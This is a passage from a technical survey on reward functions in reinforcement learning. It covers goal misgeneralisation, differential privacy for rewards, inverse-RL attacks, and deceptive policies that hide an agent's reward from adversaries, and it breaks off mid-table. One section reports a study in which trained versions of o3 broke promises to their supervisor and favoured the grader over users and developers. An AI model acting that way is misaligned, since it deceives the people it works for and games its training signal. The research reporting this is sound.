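where G is the return that followed the action, η is a small step size, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more probable. The reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network. It need not be an input to the network, and the finished policy need not contain any representation of it.

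In the two-room world, this training makes "switch" more likely in A and "stay" more likely in B. If someone then swaps the buttons, the trained network fails just like the agent that copied the policy, unless the designer retrains it or it has learned to plan.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes this into a general objection. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would have to prefer the reward to the pizza. He argues that training does not generally produce such agents, because the reward shapes the agent's habits and does not become its goal. In 2023 he limited the claim to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

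The online writer Gwern disputed this, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* summarises his view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An algorithm that plans with an explicit reward function optimises it, and even simple policy-gradient training may produce a network that has learned to plan towards reward internally. Finding out whether a particular network does this requires experiments.

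In the best-known early experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game with a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent earned full reward in training, but it had learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and it pursued the wrong goal when the coin was somewhere else. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct.

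The cause is the same ambiguity an observer faces in inverse reinforcement learning. In the training levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end had the same optimal policies, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the intended one. As with the sealed room, the two rewards could be distinguished only in a different environment.

Later evidence suggests that some trained models do track their reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. During this training, an automatic process called the grader scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does whatever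 the grader rewards. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse.

They then put each copy in a situation where it had to break a promise to its supervisor in order to complete a task:

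| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. The average preference for the grader over users and developers across 14 coding tests also rose during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests. In another experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

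The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce models whose behaviour depends on what they believe about the reward. It doesn't refute Turner's basic point, which Højmark and colleagues accept, that a model can earn a high reward without representing it. Nor does it show that the models value reward for its own sake, since a model might also please its grader to protect some other goal.

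A defender of Ng and Russell can reply that none of this is an objection to the reward as a definition of the task. In the coin game, the reward function correctly specified what the agent should do, and running past the coin counts as a mistake only by that standard. The rules of chess define winning correctly even if a program trained on them plays badly. Ng and Russell compared two ways of defining a task and said nothing about whether a given training method would produce a policy that follows the definition.

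The reply is sound, but it makes the claim less useful in practice. A designer who relies on training has to supply both the right reward and the right environments, such as levels where the coin is in different places. Many environments may be needed, and they are as much a part of the specification as the walls of the maze were. Højmark and colleagues point out that more environments may not be enough for a model that tracks its grader, because it can earn full marks in all of them without adopting the intended goal.

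The reward used in training may not be the one that an observer of the trained agent should look for. On levels with the coin in different places, the coin agent's behaviour would fit a reward for moving right better than a reward for getting the coin. The inferred reward would misdescribe what the designers wanted, but it would predict the agent's next move more accurately than their reward function.

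## Adding noise to the reward: differential privacy and its cost

A reward function that predicts an agent's next move is useful to the agent's adversaries as well as to those who learn from its behaviour. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, give the example of forest rangers who patrol to monitor wildlife. Their reward is higher in areas with more animals, so poachers who infer it from the patrol routes learn where to hunt. Similarly, a network defence program may keep switching a computer network between configurations to make it harder to attack. Its reward for each configuration reflects how easily an intruder could take control, so an intruder who infers the reward learns which configurations are most vulnerable.

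A recommender system's reward is more personal because it comes from the ratings a user gives to the recommended items. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* raises the possibility that an adversary could recover those ratings from the policy. In a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) name IRL as one of two representative privacy attacks.

Encrypting an agent's messages doesn't keep its reward function private if others can see what it does. Other drivers see a car's route, and an electricity company sees how much power a customer uses. In *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) therefore add random noise to the reward function before the agent plans with it, so the agent optimises a slightly wrong reward.

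### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy began as a way to protect databases. A statistics office that adds suitable noise to an average income can publish it without revealing much about any one person. When the method is applied to a reward function, the database is the table of rewards, which has one entry for each state and action.

The definition of differential privacy depends on which tables the noise must make hard to tell apart. Benvenuti and colleagues call two tables adjacent if they differ in exactly one entry, by at most b. Suppose b is 1 and the reward in the two-room world depends only on the room, so the table has two entries. The true table, (0, 1), is adjacent to (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5), but not to (1, 0), which differs in both entries.

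A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent tables x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both 0, the output has the same distribution for every table, so it reveals nothing about the reward but also cannot depend on it. If ε is 1, changing one entry can multiply the probability of an output by about 2.7. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is very little protection. The small number δ allows for rare outputs that exceed this limit. Benvenuti and colleagues give typical values of 0.1 to 10 for ε and 0 to 0.05 for δ.

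Tables that aren't adjacent still get some protection, because a chain of adjacent tables connects them. Going from (0, 1) to (1, 0) takes two steps, through (1, 1), so the factor is at most e^(2ε), with a larger δ.

Differential privacy is also immune to post-processing, which means that no calculation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the secret again. If the agent plans only with the noisy table, the guarantee also covers its policy, its movements, an observer's recording of them, and any reward the observer infers from the recording, whether by a current or future IRL method.

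*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) expresses the same principle in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under two different secrets. Processing what an observer sees can't increase this distance. But the guarantee has to cover everything the observer sees. If rangers plan their patrols from a noisy table but build their watchtowers where the animals really are, the noise won't protect the animals.

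### Planning with a noisy table

For a single agent, the method of Benvenuti and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose ε, δ and b.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the noise, σ = (b/2ε)(q + √(q² + 2ε)), where q is the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ.
3. Add independent normal noise with this standard deviation to every entry of the reward table.
4. Find the best policy for the noisy table, for example by value iteration, and follow it.

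If δ is 0.01, q is about 2.33. With ε and b both at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.52. Doubling b doubles the standard deviation, because the noise has to mask a difference twice as large.

Benvenuti and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the noisy table. For one agent and a table of K entries, the expected size of the largest error is at most

σ [ √(2/π) + √((1 − 2/π)(K − 1)) ]

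For the two-room table, the bound is 3.54 and the exact figure is about 2.85. Both are much larger than the difference of 1 that the agent has to detect. The bound can also be used to choose ε. In the two-room world, an ε of about 10.4 is enough to keep the expected largest error below 0.5.

A designer may care less about the size of the errors than about whether the best state stays the best. If the highest reward exceeds the second-highest by a gap g, it remains the larger of the two with probability Φ(g/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that it remains the highest overall is at most this value, because in a large table some other entry may receive an unusually high error and overtake it.

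### The cost of privacy

Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the "cost of privacy" to measure what an agent loses by protecting its information. They protected the dynamics instead of the reward, randomising the transition probabilities so that they stay non-negative and add up to one, which normal noise would not ensure. In their example, a corporation has researched which of four startups is likely to succeed, and its choice of acquisition could reveal the results to competitors.

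Benvenuti and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different quantity. Gohari and colleagues take the policy found with the noisy model and compare its value in that model with its value in the true one. Benvenuti and colleagues compare two policies, the one that is optimal for the noisy reward and the one that is optimal for the true reward:

cost of privacy = | V(private policy) − V(optimal policy) |

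For example, suppose the noise changes the two-room rewards from (0, 1) to (−1, 3). The agent still goes to B and stays there, so the second definition, which measures lost performance, gives a cost of privacy of zero. A measure like that of Gohari and colleagues would give 20, the difference between the planned return from B (30) and the true return (10), even though the agent performs no worse.

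To calculate it, Benvenuti and colleagues evaluate each policy by repeated sweeps, as in value iteration, except that each sweep uses the policy's own action instead of the best one. With n states and m actions, the total work is nm(K₁ + K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of sweeps for the two policies. To bring the cost within η of its exact value, the optimal policy needs

K₁ = log(4R_max / (η(1 − γ)²)) / log(1/γ)

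sweeps, rounded up, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. In the two-room world with η at 0.01, that makes 101. The formula for K₂ uses the largest noisy reward instead, so more noise adds sweeps only logarithmically.

This calculation uses the true reward, so its result is not private. If the owner of the agent in the two-room world announces that the noise caused no loss of reward, everyone learns that the agent chose the better room. The owner also can't keep redrawing the noise until the loss is acceptably low. An owner who insisted on no loss would always end up with an agent that goes to B, which is the behaviour the noise was supposed to conceal.

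### What privacy costs in two rooms

In the two-room world, the agent goes to whichever room has the higher noisy reward and stays there. The difference between the two noisy rewards is 1 plus the difference between two independent errors, which has a standard deviation of √2σ, or 3.57 at ε = 1. The rewards therefore swap order with probability Φ(−1/3.57), or about 39 per cent. An agent that starts in B and wrongly leaves for A earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, so it loses 9 of its possible 10. The expected loss is 0.39 × 9, or about 3.5.

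| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of choosing the wrong room | Expected loss from B, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.48 | 49% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.52 | 39% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 3% | 0.25 |

An agent that chose a room by tossing a coin would lose 4.5 on average, hardly more than it loses with privacy at ε = 0.1. The loss of 3.5 at ε = 1 is also an average. The agent loses nothing 61 per cent of the time and almost everything the rest of the time.

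Suppose an observer knows that one room gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but has no idea which is which. Once the agent settles in a room, the observer can be 61 per cent sure that it is the better one at ε = 1, and 97 per cent sure at ε = 10. These percentages are also the agent's chances of choosing the better room, so in this world any improvement in the agent's chances makes the observer more confident by the same amount.

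Watching for longer doesn't help the observer if the agent draws the noise once and keeps the resulting policy. But if the agent draws new noise every morning, its mistakes average out. After 100 days at ε = 1, the room it has chosen more often has about a 98 per cent chance of being the better one.

### Several agents

Benvenuti and colleagues designed their method for teams of agents. Each agent has its own reward table, with an entry for each of its actions in every joint state of the team. A central computer, the aggregator, averages these tables into a joint one and plans for the whole team.

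The noise can go in at two places. With input perturbation, each agent adds noise to its own table before sending it, so the aggregator never sees a true reward. With output perturbation, the agents send their true tables and the aggregator adds noise to the joint one. In most applications of differential privacy, output perturbation does less damage, but here it does more. With δ at 0.01 and ε and b at 1, the standard deviations are:

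| Agents | Input perturbation | Output perturbation, as published | Output perturbation, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 5.05 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 2.52 | 129.3 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 66,174 | 129 |

The published figures for output perturbation match a team in which each agent has four actions. Changing one entry in an agent's own table changes one entry in the joint table for each combination of the other agents' actions. With ten agents, that is 4⁹, or 262,144, entries, and the noise has to mask the changes in all of them together.

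Benvenuti and colleagues overestimate this change. They add up the sizes of all the individual changes, but Gaussian noise only needs to be scaled to the square root of the sum of their squares. For ten agents, that value is 512 times smaller, and the last column uses it. Input perturbation still leaves less noise in the joint table, because the aggregator averages ten independent errors, which reduces the noise to about 0.80.

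### Why the published losses are smaller

In Benvenuti and colleagues' main simulation, two agents on a 4 by 4 grid must meet in the same corner. Staying there together earns 5, everything else earns −1, and the agents sometimes slip. The researchers averaged 1,000 noisy policies at each level of privacy. With input perturbation at ε = 1.3, the team lost only about 5 per cent of its return, and planning took 0.016 per cent more computation. They conclude that privacy and performance are surprisingly compatible.

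At ε = 0.1, the average loss was 108 per cent. The loss can exceed 100 per cent because most rewards are negative, so a bad policy can have a negative return. Raising the reward for the corner from 5 to 50 reduced the loss at ε = 0.1 to 1.5 per cent.

These losses are much smaller than in the two-room world mainly because the gap between rewards is larger relative to b. In the two rooms, the gap equals b, so changing one entry by b is enough to remove the agent's reason to prefer B. On the grid, the corner is worth 6 or 51 more than anything else, while b is only 2. Averaging over the two agents also reduces the noise. In addition, δ seems to be 0.1, as in the paper's other team simulation, which makes the noise about a third smaller than at 0.01.

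The noise may also have been too weak. Benvenuti and colleagues calculate that the corner has at most a 62.61 per cent chance of keeping the highest reward at ε = 0.1, and at most a 99.61 per cent chance at ε = 1. These figures fit b = 1. With the stated b = 2, they would be about 56 and 91 per cent.

More importantly, the noise does little harm when the gap is large because the guarantee then covers less of what an observer wants to know. On the grid, an adversary wants to find the goal. Moving the goal to another square means lowering one entry of an agent's table by 6 and raising another by 6, which takes six steps when b = 2. At ε = 1.3, the guarantee therefore allows observations to change the odds between the two goals by a factor of up to e^7.8, or about 2,400, even before counting δ.

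The same thing happens in the two-room world. If B gives 10 instead of 1, and b and ε stay at 1, the agent chooses the wrong room only 0.3 per cent of the time and loses about 0.2 per cent of its return on average. But the observer can now be 99.7 per cent sure which room is better. The noise hides only whether B is worth 10 or 11. That may be enough protection for a user's rating, but the rangers need to hide where the animals are.

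Only one of the simulations includes an adversary. A fast vehicle flies towards a target through points on a 20 by 20 grid, and the adversary predicts the destination from its position, speed and acceleration. Without noise, the adversary identified the target when the vehicle was 101.5 kilometres away. At ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 kilometres closer before this happened. The adversary assumed a simple flight path and did not use IRL, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an observer who tries to recover the reward. The guarantee also stopped applying 80 kilometres from the target, because the vehicle switched the privacy off there and flew straight to the target.

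### An attempt to reconstruct protected rewards

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* tests protected policies against inverse reinforcement learning. Prakash and colleagues created 24 maps, half of them 5 by 5 and half 10 by 10, for FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They trained agents with eight private algorithms: one version of value iteration, four of deep Q-networks, which learn the return from each action, and three of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The algorithms add noise at different points during planning or training, not to the reward table itself.

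Each algorithm ran on every map ten times with each of nine privacy budgets, from ε = 0.1 to no privacy, for a total of 17,280 runs. The adversary knew the dynamics and the finished policy, and used Ng and Russell's linear program to reconstruct the reward. Prakash and colleagues scaled the true and reconstructed rewards to the same length, measured the distance between them in three ways, and counted how many rewards had changed sign.

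None of the four distance measures showed a clear trend as ε fell, for any algorithm, and the distances were similar with and without privacy. If the noise protected the reward, the distances should have grown. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making the policy private does not make the reward private, and that existing methods leave a serious gap in protection.

This could mean either that the private policies leak the reward or that the attack is too weak to do better against an unprotected policy than against a heavily protected one.

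For several maps, the rewards reconstructed from private value iteration show recognisable features, such as a row of obstacles or a block of valuable squares, which is some evidence of a leak. The amount of noise added to value iteration also depends on a doubtful proof. Prakash and colleagues derive a limit on how far the values can move when the reward changes by 1, which for two states would be 2. But in the two-room world, raising the reward in B from 1 to 2 moves the values from 9 and 10 to 18 and 20, a distance of about 13. The algorithm may therefore provide less privacy than its ε suggests.

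The other seven algorithms train neural networks, for which a real guarantee is hard to achieve. According to *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025), no earlier work had "convincingly tackled deep RL problems with differential privacy guarantees", even fairly small ones.

The evidence for a weak attack is stronger. At ε = 0.1, private value iteration adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2,080 to every value update. Unless the rewards were enormous, this should hide the differences between neighbouring squares and make the policy nearly random. No attack can recover much about the reward from a random policy. If the distance is the same for that policy as for an unprotected one, the attack probably didn't recover much from the unprotected one either, at least by these measures.

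Repeated runs also gave almost identical results. In most of the cases Prakash and colleagues checked, the variance of each reconstructed reward was about 10⁻¹⁹, which is effectively zero. With so much noise, separate runs should have produced different policies and different reconstructions. The researchers fixed the random seed, so the runs may have used the same noise. Or the linear program may have returned the same reward for different policies, as it does in the corridor of three rooms whenever the agent always goes east.

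The distance measures add to the doubt. In the two-room world, the program's answer of (−1, 1) ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, (0, 1). But when each is scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, the distance between them is 1, out of a maximum of 2. An answer of zero for both rooms, which contains no information about the agent, would also be at a distance of 1 from the true reward.

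Prakash and colleagues take the similarity to the unprotected case as a sign that experimental error is not the cause. However, a test that gives the same score with and without protection cannot show whether the protection works. It would help to run the same attack on policies unrelated to the reward. If the distances were larger for those policies, the private policies would be leaking information about the reward.

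### Closeness between rewards

Chirra and colleagues accept the finding of a leak, but they also object more fundamentally to using differential privacy for rewards. Differential privacy makes a reward hard to distinguish from numerically close ones, but numerical closeness has little to do with which behaviour is best. For example, (0, 0.001) and (0, −0.001) are almost equal but favour different behaviour. Making a reward hard to distinguish from its neighbours is therefore of little use if most of them have the same optimal policy.

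The two-room world with b at 1 is an extreme case. No table adjacent to (0, 1) gives A the higher reward. The adjacent tables (0, 0) and (1, 1) come closest, but they only make the rooms equal, so reaching a table that favours A takes a second step.

This is a good reason to consider the task when choosing b, but the method is still useful. At ε = 1, the observer of the two rooms is still only 61 per cent sure. A designer who wants to hide which of two places is better can set b to the size of the change that would reverse their order. This strengthens the protection but increases the agent's losses.

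Chirra and colleagues measured rewards in a more suitable way. They used the EPIC distance, which ignores potential shaping and scale, as Skalse and Abate's measure does. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Their observer used maximum entropy IRL and knew exactly how often the agent visited each state and took each action there. They tested deep Q-learning with functional noise, one of the eight algorithms in the FrozenLake study, against their own method, which deliberately misleads the observer and comes in several variants:

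| Environment | Functional noise | Best variant of their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Four Rooms | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The differences are small, although Chirra and colleagues present them as showing that their method is better. The noisy algorithm also hid the reward much better than another variant of their method, which scored 0.39, 0.62 and 0.57. At least one noise-based method therefore conceals the reward quite well when the test uses a suitable distance and a stronger attack.

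It may do so by ignoring the reward. In the FrozenLake study, the same algorithm earned much lower returns than the other seven. Chirra and colleagues found that its return varied widely between runs and that adjusting the amount of noise gave little control over the return. They also object that differential privacy guarantees no minimum return. This objection applies to Benvenuti and colleagues' method too, as the all-or-nothing losses in the two rooms show.

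### Protecting the data behind a reward

Most work on private reinforcement learning from 2025 and 2026 protects the people whose data went into the reward or the training, not the reward function itself. Differential privacy is better suited to this goal because one person among thousands has little influence, so a little noise can hide it without changing which actions are best.

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) train a language model's reward model with differential privacy and derive the policy from it as post-processing. Benvenuti and colleagues use the same basic design. Cho and Sun protect the complete record of each interaction: the prompt, two responses and the user's preference between them. In their example, a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area asks about changing medication for early-onset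 Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but its details together could identify the person.

They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the loss a learner already has from limited data. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, their method outperformed earlier private methods at every privacy level. The private reward model is used only to choose between responses from the original model, so noise in the reward can lead to a poor choice but cannot damage the original model.

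*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features and may change between episodes. The algorithm averages the weights over a batch of episodes, adds Gaussian noise to the average, and then limits the resulting rewards to between 0 and 1. Each episode has only a small effect on the average, so little noise is needed.

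Some policies are private without any added noise. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) study the exponential policies used in RLHF, where η is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. These policies have almost the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. If one person's data can change any estimated reward by at most Δ, a single action from such a policy has an ε of 2Δ/η. But the guarantee weakens with each further action an observer sees. An observer who sees enough actions can estimate their probabilities and use the maximum entropy model to recover the differences between the rewards.

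The performance lost by protecting data also depends on the task. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports on language models trained with automatically checked answers, using privacy protection to hide which prompts the developers used. Private training kept most of the improvement on two mathematical benchmarks, and on one of them the result hardly changed down to ε = 1. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it kept only 45 per cent of the improvement. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that, without protection, such prompts can be detected by comparing the model's behaviour before and after training.

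None of these experiments measures whether an observer can recover a protected reward function. Stronger attacks than the one in the FrozenLake study now exist. For example, Beigi and colleagues recovered rewards that correlated closely with the true ones, but only from language models without privacy noise.

*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming and Bombari, 2026) gives some idea of when such an attack would succeed. It proves that, under suitable assumptions about training data with d dimensions, an attacker cannot accurately reconstruct the data from a private model if the privacy budget is far below d. In one type of model, a simple attack works if the budget is far above d. If the data vary in only s dimensions, the threshold falls from d to s.

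They did not study reward functions, but if the same holds for them, a succinct reward is harder to protect. A reward table for a 10 by 10 grid has 100 entries, but if an attacker knows that the reward is a weighted sum of three features, only the three weights are secret. A privacy budget that would protect 100 unrelated rewards could then be far too large.

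## Hiding the reward by acting differently

Adding noise to a reward table is risky because the agent may lose none of its return or almost all of it. The agent can instead plan with its exact reward and choose a policy that reveals less about that reward. Using the exact reward lets it calculate each policy's return and rule out any policy whose return is below a chosen minimum.

### Randomising with a floor on return

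Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, used such a floor to make patrols less predictable. In one of their examples, unmanned aircraft watch over food convoys in a humanitarian crisis, and anyone who can predict the aircraft's movements can shoot them down or attack a convoy. The researchers assume the worst, that the adversary knows the policy and can work out the current state. They therefore look for the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn enough:

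maximise Σ x(s) H(s)

subject to return ≥ E_min

Here x(s) is how often the agent is expected to visit state s, H(s) is the entropy of its choice of action there, and E_min is the floor.

On ten random MDPs with 28 to 40 states, an agent could reach the highest possible entropy and still earn about half of the best return. This was harder for teams. Two aircraft that had to fire at a landmine together to destroy it did not reach maximum entropy even when they gave up half of their return, because a random choice by one can spoil the other's.

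In the two-room world, suppose the agent starts in B and picks B with probability p at every step, whichever room it is in. It earns 1 on the first step. The later steps have a total weight of 9 and each earn p on average, so the return is 1 + 9p. No policy with that return has more entropy.

Suppose an observer knows that the agent picks the better room with probability p, but at first has no idea which room is better. Each time the agent picks B, the odds that B is better rise by a factor of p/(1 − p), and each time it picks A, they fall by the same factor.

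| Chance of picking B | Return, out of 10 | Average number of choices before the observer is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 7.75 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 37 |
| 55% | 5.95 | 136 |
| 50% | 5.5 | Never |

At p = 0.9 the agent's return falls by only 0.9, but two or three choices are enough to reveal its reward function. At p = 0.6 it loses more than a third of its return, and the reward function stays hidden for about 37 steps. Hiding the reward function completely reduces the return to 5.5.

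The agent would do better to toss its weighted coin only once, at the start, and then stay in the room it picked. This also earns 1 + 9p on average, but when p = 0.6, an observer who sees only that run can never be more than 60 per cent sure. If the agent tosses the coin again every morning, the observer can again count how often it picks each room.

### Why randomising reveals the reward

The method hides the agent's next action, as Paruchuri and colleagues wanted, but Chirra and colleagues prove that it does not hide the reward. They consider an agent that maximises entropy subject to any floor on return above that of the uniformly random policy. An observer who knows the agent's true occupancy measure can apply maximum entropy IRL to it and recover a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

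The proof has three steps:

1. The entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and the floor is a linear constraint. There is therefore a number λ for which the agent's policy also maximises entropy + λ × return, with no floor. λ must be positive, since otherwise the agent would act uniformly at random and miss the floor.
2. Maximising entropy + λ × return is exactly how the maximum entropy model expects an agent with the reward λR to behave. The agent therefore fits the observer's model perfectly.
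3. The observer finds some reward that produces the same policy. Two rewards with the same maximum entropy policy differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't change the order of policies. Neither does multiplying a reward by a positive number.

In the two-room world, a floor of 9.1 makes the agent pick B 90 per cent of the time, so the observer infers a gap of 2.44, which is λ times the true gap of 1. With the floor at 6.4, the inferred gap is 0.45. Lowering the floor shrinks the inferred gap but never reverses it.

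The theorem needs a small correction for the case where the floor equals the best possible return. The agent then never makes a mistake, and no finite reward fits its behaviour under this model. So an agent that does not try to hide its reward can reveal less than one that randomises. In the corridor of three rooms, an optimal agent always goes east, whether the middle room is worth 0 or 0.5. An agent that randomises as described here makes different mistakes in the two cases, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell which case it is.

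The theorem assumes that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the exact frequencies, and it guarantees the ranking only in the environment where the agent was acting. Chirra and colleagues add a bound for a limited number of recordings, but it is useful only if the recordings outnumber the possible policies, and a 10 by 10 grid has 2^200 deterministic policies alone. In their experiments, though, the best policy for the reward recovered from ten trajectories earned almost as much as the true optimum, even when the floor was very low.

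### Misleading policies

Randomising spreads the agent's time away from the best state over all the other states, so the best state still stands out. The agent can hide the best state and give up less reward by spending all that time in a single other state.

Suppose there are ten rooms, the agent can go from any room to any other in one step, and only B has a reward. Picking rooms uniformly at random hides B completely but earns only 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. An agent that splits its choices evenly between B and one decoy room earns 5.5. An observer who counts visits can rule out the other eight rooms but can't tell which of these two is better. If the agent picks the decoy 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, it earns 4.6 and the observer wrongly concludes that the decoy is better.

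In the two-room world, by contrast, every step the agent spends outside B is spent in A, so it can make A look better only by earning less than it would with full concealment.

Chirra and colleagues automate the search for decoys. They give the agent a second reward, the "anti-reward", which is high for behaviour that the optimal policy would avoid. The agent maximises the anti-reward while keeping its true return above a minimum. One version of the anti-reward favours actions that the optimal policy is unlikely to take, and another favours states that it seldom visits.

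The next table gives the correlation between the true reward and the reward a maximum entropy observer recovered, so lower numbers mean better concealment. Functional noise is the differentially private method from the previous section.

| Environment | Functional noise | Anti-reward based on actions | Anti-reward based on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
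| Frozen Lake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The correlations support the same conclusion as the distances reported earlier. In a separate comparison on random MDPs, the version based on actions had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.30. Its clearer advantage is the floor, which lets the owner choose the loss in advance.

That separate comparison was with randomisation. Each cell gives the correlation and then the EPIC distance, for which higher numbers mean better concealment:

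| Environment | Randomisation | Anti-reward based on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 by 5 | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.64 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 by 10 | 0.56, 0.46 | 0.14, 0.65 |
| Four Rooms, 9 by 9 | 0.77, 0.29 | 0.05, 0.69 |
| Four Rooms, 13 by 13 | 0.41, 0.52 | 0.05, 0.69 |
| Network defence | 0.09, 0.70 | 0.22, 0.67 |

Misleading the observer usually works far better than randomising. Chirra and colleagues write that misleading works better in every environment, but in network defence randomising did better on both measures. Even there, randomising may not have protected the network much. The reward the observer inferred from only ten trajectories of the randomised policy still led to a nearly optimal policy, so an intruder would have learned which configurations matter even though the individual reward values were wrong.

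Chirra and colleagues point out that a misleading policy is deterministic, so its next action is easy to predict, a weakness that randomisation was meant to fix. They propose preparing several misleading policies with different decoys and choosing among them at random. If each policy meets the floor, so does the mixture.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a related method with an adjustable amount of concealment. The method measures the margin by which the agent's true utility function explains its choices, then makes the smallest change to those choices that shrinks the margin by a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. When the fraction is 1, the margin is zero and the true utility function only just explains the choices. An observer who prefers explanations with a large margin, as Ng and Russell did, would then have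 no reason to pick the true one.

### Observers who know the method

Chirra and colleagues also tested their method against two observers who expect deception instead of taking the agent's behaviour at face value. Both observers sort the places the agent visits into clusters and fit a reward to one cluster, either the most visited or one picked at random. They recovered less of the reward than ordinary IRL did, which Chirra and colleagues take as evidence that their method is robust.

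These are weak opponents, however. A misleading method is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, a function from rewards to policies, and an observer who knows the function can try to invert it. If the agent in the ten rooms always spends 60 per cent of its choices on the decoy, an informed observer picks the room it chooses second most often. To hide its reward from that observer, the agent has to decide by a secret coin toss whether B or the decoy gets the larger share, and must not repeat the toss too often. Differential privacy, in contrast, keeps its guarantee even if the observer knows exactly how the noise works.

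### The price of deception

In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) calculate in advance how much return an agent can lose by deceiving an observer. They distinguish three kinds of deception. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion, targeted deception to a particular wrong conclusion, and equivocal deception makes a false goal look as likely as the real one. In each case, the agent maximises its return plus a deception term weighted by β.

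For diversionary deception, the term is β times D, the squared distance between the agent's occupancy measure and that of the optimal policy. The optimal policy has D = 0, so its score is just its return, R*. The policy that the agent chooses must score at least as much:

R + βD ≥ R*, and therefore R* − R ≤ βD

The visits always total 1/(1 − γ), so D is bounded and the largest possible loss grows in proportion to β. Similar arguments give linear bounds for the other two aims.

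The bounds can be very loose. In the two-room world, an equivocal agent that starts in B maximises T_B − β(T_B − T_A)², where T_A and T_B are its discounted times in the two rooms. These times sum to 10, so when β exceeds 0.025, the best choice is T_B = 5 + 1/(8β). With β at 0.1, the agent earns 6.25, which is 3.75 below the maximum of 10, while the bound of 100β allows a loss of 10. The actual loss stays below 5 however large β becomes.

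Kim and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated network of five machines, where an intruder wants to tell the real machines from the decoys. Each machine can be normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and at every step it can wait, defend itself or reset. The intruder applies three IRL methods to 500 recordings of 500 steps each, scores each machine by the rewards it appears to have, and attacks the highest-scoring one.

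At the strengths that Kim and colleagues recommend, the system kept 98.0 and 99.1 per cent of its best return for diversionary deception in two scenarios, and at least 99.9 per cent for the other two aims. Targeted deception was also the most reliable. In all 100 runs, an intruder using the neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL attacked a decoy that the defender had chosen, and the same was true at all the higher strengths tested.

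Diversionary deception was much less even. The table shows how often the same intruder attacked a real machine:

| Strength β | One real machine, four decoys | Two real machines, three decoys |
|---|---|---|
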